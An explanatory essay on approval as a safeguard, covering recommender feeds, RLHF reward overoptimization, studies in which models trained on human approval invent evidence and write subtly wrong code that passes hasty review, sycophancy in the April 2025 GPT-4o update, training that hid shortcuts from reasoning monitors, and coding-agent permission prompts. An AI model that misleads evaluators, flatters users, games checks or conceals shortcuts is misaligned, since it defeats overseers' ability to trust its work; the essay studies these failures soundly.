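Effort also makes people less likely to choose what they say they want. In another recent experiment, making it easier to follow news pages brought people's choices closer to their stated preferences.

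Behaviour that a feed has shaped can be hard to interpret. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. The platform made randomly chosen users more likely to see these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. According to the researchers, many users liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated, so it updated its estimates from their responses and kept showing them related videos.

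Luo and colleagues describe this as a correction that improved the match between users and videos. On the revealed preference view, the campaign gave people more of what they wanted, but judged by its purpose, it kept them awake. The usage data fit both descriptions equally well.

### When the survey and the usage data disagree

In 2020, Facebook faced a conflict between what users said about posts and how they behaved. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts down the feed. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly,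 which left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits. The company approved this version. A spokesman said that Facebook never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

The survey and the visit count measured different things, so their results were compatible. Someone can enjoy a rumour, come back for more and correctly believe that it does harm. Facebook could learn from the visit count how much use it would lose through stronger demotion, but not how much harm was acceptable to avoid that loss.

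A disagreement may also disappear with time. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months, according to an account that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Facebook kept a group of users on a ranking with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Companies typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature, so the experiments could easily have favoured the wrong version in both cases. These are a few examples from companies that run thousands of tests, and they don't show that higher quality always increases use in the long run.

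Usage data should therefore carry more weight against some of an approver's objections than others. If the approver predicts that people will use a new feed less, a long enough experiment can show whether that is true, just as sales showed whether the marketers' guesses about adverts were right.

Longer visits are not evidence that users won't regret the time they spend. In the numerical example, a visit of 13 items was worth either 3.9 or nothing. Better evidence comes from decisions people make away from the feed, such as whether they return months later, what limits they set in advance, and how much they value the app after a break. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so fewer visits are a more serious warning than shorter ones. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, however small, and many people open an app out of habit.

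An approver may also object that a feed harms people other than the user, for example by spreading false rumours. Data on the user's clicks, visits and satisfaction can't show that this objection is wrong. The audit's third feed gave people more of what they said they wanted but kept the attacks on their opponents.

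## Experiments in which models were trained on human approval

A feed learns mostly from what people do and less from what they say they want, but many developers of language models use approval itself as the training target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and software adjusts the model until its answers score highly. Such a loop can learn to pass its own human approval check without anyone intending it.

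### How training on approval works

RLHF usually starts from a model that already imitates good answers. People compare two of its answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formula the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 1 point higher than B, that chance is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. This last stage needs no new human ratings, so it can cover far more answers than people could rate.

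Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish an answer's true quality, the rating a person gives it in limited time, and the reward model's prediction of that rating. The model is trained only on the prediction. A final human check can catch errors in the prediction, because a person who looks at the result can see that it is bad and reject it. The check helps much less when people's ratings differ from true quality, because the approver probably misses the same flaws as the raters.

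Suppose a model can't answer a certain question. Raters approve 40% of wrong answers in plain language and 60% of wrong answers that include an invented statistic, and the reward model has learned to predict these rates. If the model writes both kinds equally often, the average predicted approval is 50%. Training favors answers that score above average, so invented statistics become more common, even though nobody asked for them and they make the answers no more accurate. The same mechanism can produce sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. But where the model can find the right answer, raters' preference for correct answers makes those more common, so training on approval can also improve accuracy.

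### Optimizing a predicted rating too far

Measuring how far a reward model's predictions drift from real human ratings would take a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score, the gold score, as the true rating. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized a language model against each smaller model.

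They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, so there is selection but no training. The other method was reinforcement learning, as in the last stage of RLHF. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

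Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The imitation's own score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, with α setting the gold score's early rise and β its later decline. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

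Those two multiples mean very different things in practice. If the best-of-n peak came at 1,000 samples, it would take about 50 billion to lose the whole gain. In reinforcement learning each step builds on the last, and without a penalty d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 2,700, if the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues did find that the best-of-n formula, fitted on up to 1,000 samples, predicted the results up to 60,000.

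Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. Developers often penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point, though this may depend on the settings. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits those methods too, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

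A human checkpoint can work well against this failure. The gold score stands in for people's ratings, so a developer who collected new ratings during the run would see them fall and could return to an earlier version. But the experiment treats the gold score as always right, so it doesn't show what happens when raters approve wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues studied such raters with two tasks that have known answers. In the reading task, a model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chooses between the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and argues for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established which option was correct. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of its tests, of which there are 34 on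 average.

The researchers trained models on three rewards. For reading, one reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated such arguments without a time limit. Another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, there were too few ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in its set. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average.

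People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without being told which was which. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions.

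| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers questions that both models got wrong, about 100 in each setting. The sampling error on each difference is about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points.

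Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the rise in evaluators' errors. Readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain statistically, because it comes from only ten people.

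After training, the model's wrong answers were harder to recognize. Before training, its arguments for a wrong option were often irrelevant or self-contradictory. Afterwards they were more consistent and included selectively quoted or invented evidence that evaluators found convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first. Some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote but failed most of the full test set. The model had never seen the evaluators' tests, but it had been rewarded for programs that passed simple tests.

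As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of human approval. In the reading task, the model was rewarded only for choosing the correct option, and in the programming task only for code that passed the full set of tests. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. False approvals increased much less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, this was partly because the model was not rewarded for good explanations, so its arguments were unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

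### Bugs in the experiment

The control suggests that the rewards caused the problem, but it can't show that the main experiment resembled ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may account for much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

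A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online discussion of the criticism, asked an AI model to search the code and reported that it had found truncated inputs, but had not checked this. Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data lists the question and the options as the reading model's input, but not the passage. If the model saw little or none of the passage, it had almost no way to become more accurate and could learn little except persuasion. A commercial developer would normally give the model the text.

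The criticism weakens the claim about what standard RLHF does more than it weakens the evidence about evaluators. However the wrong answers in the reading task came about, experienced people working to a time limit approved 65% to 70% of them. The programming task has a different limitation, because its reward deliberately imitated a hasty reviewer. It therefore shows what happens when a loop optimizes against a very weak check. A developer who can run all 34 tests would have no reason to reward a program for passing two.

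### Picking the version that voters like best

A developer can also take advantage of approval without training on it, by making many versions of a model and publishing the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, whose ranking had become a standard way to compare models. Users vote for one of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use.

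The researchers found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories.

One model was entered twice under different names to see how much luck could affect the scores. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin represents a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical versions would on average score about 20 points too high through luck alone.

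The gain is larger when the versions actually differ. Two variants of another model, both of which its developers considered strong, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Simulations by Singh and colleagues also show large gains, but the paper is inconsistent about their size, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every provider may test several versions of a model, and that the selection bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. According to The Decoder, it also defended the practice, arguing that helping developers suit millions of people's preferences is good. Most of the researchers who criticized the site worked at Cohere, which enters its own models there, as their paper discloses.

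The operators are right about luck, provided that people keep voting on the same model. If one of two identical models scored higher by luck, new votes would move its score back towards its true value. The operators are also right that choosing a truly more popular version gives voters something they prefer. But the model on the site may not be the one released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the released version to the ranking. The site, now called Arena, has rules dated April 2026 that require companies to confirm in writing that a model they test before release is identical to the one they will publish.

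Those rules can't show whether voters prefer better answers or only a certain style. Singh and colleagues tested how much a model can gain by learning what suits the site. They trained models on different mixtures of data and measured the results on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the site's ranking. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. A company with many private versions on the site has more candidates to choose from and also collects more of this data, which it can use to learn what voters prefer.

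### More time, more people and AI assistance

Wen and colleagues didn't test whether evaluators would approve fewer wrong answers with longer time limits. Enough time must help in the reading task, since people without a time limit established the correct options. But two of the results suggest that a little more care is not enough. False approvals rose by about 24 points both with the reward model based on untimed judgements and with the one based on public votes. And the programmers who spent longer on the trained model's work still made more mistakes with it.

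Adding evaluators also helps only up to a point, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the programming task, one evaluator's judgements correlated 0.63 with another's but only 0.49 with correctness. If those figures hold for every pair, averaging five evaluators raises the correlation with correctness to 0.58. Even an unlimited number could not raise it above 0.62 (0.49/√0.63). The two-test reward correlated 0.59 with human judgement, so it predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator did.

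AI assistance may help more if it draws attention to things that people overlook. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results in 2024, using passages from the same collection as Wen and colleagues. In their debates, a tool showed people which quotations really came from the passage. People who couldn't read the passage chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

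Khan's team also found that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, whereas optimizing for approval in Wen's reading task had made the evaluators less accurate. A likely reason is that a debate judge sees the best case against each answer, while Wen's evaluators saw one argument and had to find its flaws themselves.

Critiques of a single answer can supply some of the missing opposition. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. It caught more bugs than the company's paid code reviewers, and on naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone and caught about as many real ones.

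The models that critique work and the models that make the errors are both far stronger now than in 2024, so those percentages are a poor guide to how much assistance helps today. Wen and colleagues add that most tests of such methods don't use subtle, misleading errors. Their example is a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and a probe separated the good programs from the bad almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on programs from a model trained on human approval, it did little better than guessing.

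### Penalizing what the approver reads

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model takes a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, its reasoning often includes a mention of it, so a reviewer can check the reasoning as well as the answer. A developer might be tempted to penalize such mentions in training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also acted on the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted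 only the words would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that this number also rose by 26%, to 1,260. The model would then mention about 800 shortcuts in its reasoning, down from 888, and leave out about 460, up from 112. A reviewer reading the reasoning could still catch most of the shortcuts but would miss about four times as many as before.

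When Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, though both runs were small.

Exposing the reasoning to a grader doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI found that automated graders had accidentally been given access to models' reasoning in some of its training, and presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A grader that can see the reasoning may seldom change a score because of it, whereas Google's penalty applied directly to openly discussed shortcuts. That could explain the different results, although the companies also used different models and training tasks.

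## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Human testers and automated tests had both checked it before launch, and some of the testers had doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the model came to be released despite these checks.

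### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For an update, engineers typically test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts that model using a weighted mix of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like the answers.

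The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone and together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

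OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal takes three points off a flattering answer, and each of two changes adds two points. With either change alone, a flattering answer still loses a point, so training makes flattery rarer, and an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have approved both. With both changes together, a flattering answer gains a point, so training makes flattery more common.

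### The four checks

OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of check, and described only one of them as able to block a launch.

| Check | What it covered | Blocking? | Result in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No | Generally good |
| Spot checks ("vibe checks") | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | No | Slightly off, according to some |
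| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Yes | Good enough to proceed |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | No | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out at the time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A useful test can be small. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 study, compares models by their answers to 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 tasks, with the user leaning opposite ways.

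Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The article reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the candidate too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then the company knew more than "slightly off" suggests.

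### The launch and the rollback

The managers had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because a few experts disliked how it felt. They launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The rate at which users came back had become an important measure for the product team.

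The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, so the old version was back about five days after the rollout began, compared with 79 days for Coca-Cola's old formula.

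### An A/B test that repeated the training

The new reward signal favoured answers that users liked, and the A/B test then measured the same preference. Thumbs-ups would have risen whether the answers had become more helpful or merely more flattering, so the test could not show which had happened. The testers were looking for something other than user approval, which made their opinion more informative than another million thumbs ratings.

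Recent experiments support the idea that flattery wins approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more, both to be competent and to be moral. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

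But more flattery does not always win more approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that trust and perceived competence rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the answers became sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot made more sycophantic than the baseline. The researchers note that this would fit with companies having already tuned their models to the level of sycophancy users prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human ratings like those used in RLHF and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

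If people like some validation but dislike a lot of it, they will eventually complain about a model that gives too much, but not about one that gives the amount they like best, even though that amount can still be harmful. The 2025 study reports that sycophantic AI can impair users' judgement even though users rate it more highly.

It is also unclear why users in the A/B test apparently liked the April model when others found it absurd. Compliments may please people at first but annoy them with repetition, which would fit the explanation in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Or the people who complained may have been unusual. OpenAI has not published the test data that could settle this.

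### How much weight to give unease

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over testers' vibe checks. That is right about this launch, but as with New Coke's focus groups, one case can't show how reliable such warnings are. OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

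Suppose one in ten updates with good metrics is actually bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has an 18% chance of being bad, up from 10%. Most such warnings are false alarms, so a team could easily learn to ignore them. But withholding the update is the better choice if launching a bad one does more than about 4.5 times as much harm as holding back a good one. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, and a delay of perhaps a few weeks, the harm from a bad launch could plausibly exceed that threshold.

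OpenAI had no agreed way to make this comparison. Managers were used to acting on A/B test numbers, while "felt off" had no unit or threshold. The company could have asked testers to estimate the chance of a serious problem and kept a record of their estimates. It could also have treated their unease as a reason to measure something new. Once testers had complained about excessive validation, OpenAI might have been able to measure it before the launch with a set of 60 messages like the one described above.

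A similar problem arose with a study that OpenAI ran with MIT, which followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the outcomes, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. The safety researchers still suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

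### The case for releasing first

The episode also supports a nearly opposite lesson, that a company able to reverse its mistakes quickly may do better to invest in monitoring and rollback than in a longer review. The launch exposed in three days what weeks of testing had missed, and OpenAI could undo the update. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute that rollback to automated monitoring, which had detected an increase in content flags.

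OpenAI said the April update could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Tuesday's rollback could not undo anything users might have done on the model's advice over the weekend, such as stopping a treatment or leaving a job.

Fast reversal also depends on somebody noticing the fault, and rare harm is hard to notice. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 70 people per group in an A/B test with groups of 100,000. If an update raised that number by a tenth, to 77, the difference would be well within chance variation. Detecting it reliably would take more than two million people per group. Across 500 million users, the same increase would mean 35,000 more people with such signs. In spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so even a large enough test would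 have missed the increase.

A rollback also doesn't help when the earlier version has a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI went back to its late March version, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

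The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and they can't be attributed to an update that lasted less than a week. But this kind of harm can build up over weeks of private conversation without causing a public outcry.

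### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its account of May 2, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process
- give spot checks more weight
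- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test better for compliance with the Model Spec
- let volunteers try some models early, in an opt-in "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations

OpenAI had published sycophancy test results by that August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid ones. This is good evidence that obvious flattery became less common. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects more than flattery in general.

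Outsiders have found it harder to follow progress on sycophancy since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes tests for mental health and emotional reliance but no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure it internally.

OpenAI has included the tests for mental health and emotional reliance in its standard review before launch since autumn 2025. A worse score does not automatically stop a release. GPT-5.1 Instant came out that November, although it scored slightly worse than the October version on the offline mental health test. OpenAI reported that it still did better than the August version.

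Offline testing has also become more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to preview a candidate model's behaviour by replaying past conversations through it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Such a preview could have caught an increase in flattery like April's, but only if flattery was among the behaviours being measured.

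OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. In its release notes, it announced several changes to ChatGPT's tone in 2026, including one in March that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". But unlike a June 2025 entry about voice mode, those entries don't list known limitations. The notes up to August 2026 also don't mention an opt-in alpha phase, though OpenAI had promised one only "in some cases".

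The most important promise is the hardest to check, because companies rarely announce that they dropped a candidate model after testers complained. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. That shows OpenAI is willing to stop a release, but not that it would do so because testers were uneasy about a model users liked.

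The commercial pressure remained in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

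## Approving the actions of coding agents

A developer using a coding agent may have to approve hundreds of actions a day, each within seconds, whereas OpenAI's managers had weeks of test results to consider before approving one model.

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers while it works on a program. Some of these actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code for a reviewer to find. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally handled this risk with permission prompts. Before running a command or changing a file, it showed the developer the proposed action and waited for a yes or no. A developer who recognizes the danger can refuse and prevent the harm.

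### How often developers say yes

Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, and 97% according to the company's August figures. Many other users had stopped seeing prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were broad enough to have much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

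Users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent outlines a whole job before starting, but only 3% of single actions. An answer to a plan can therefore carry up to 0.96 bits of information, about five times the 0.19 bits in an answer to a permission prompt for a single action.

Part of the difference may come from what users see. Plans are written in ordinary language, whereas *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a simpler solution, so the 39% is evidence that users steer the agent at this stage, but not that they would spot a harmful step. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

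The 97% doesn't prove carelessness either, because most prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, a user would spend about five and a half hours reading 1,000 prompts to catch at most one dangerous command. Approving everything may be sensible for someone whose files are easy to restore, but it is reckless for someone with access to a customer database.

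Developers don't seem to adjust their care in this way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action. Some 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

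Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types. These are volunteers' reports of their own habits, so they can't establish cause and effect.

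According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect growing trust less than habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. If a prompt names a script without showing its contents, even an attentive user has little basis for deciding whether to approve it.

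### One dangerous command in each session

An approval rate doesn't show whether people have good reason to trust the agent or just aren't paying attention, so Anthropic tested people with commands they should have refused. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a single prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

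Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) replaces the human approver. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals and the number of disagreements give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
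| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's verdicts, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the people who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session also can't be the main problem, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even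 near the start.

With 1,053 testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about one percentage point, but the figure may not apply to ordinary developers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer would probably be more careful with a company's database. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The testers' expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic's article calls them professional testers while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers.

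Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the share of sessions flagged may differ between modes.

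### Why people miss rare dangers

In another experiment, people did much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each, blocking 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and allowing 94.1% of the necessary ones.

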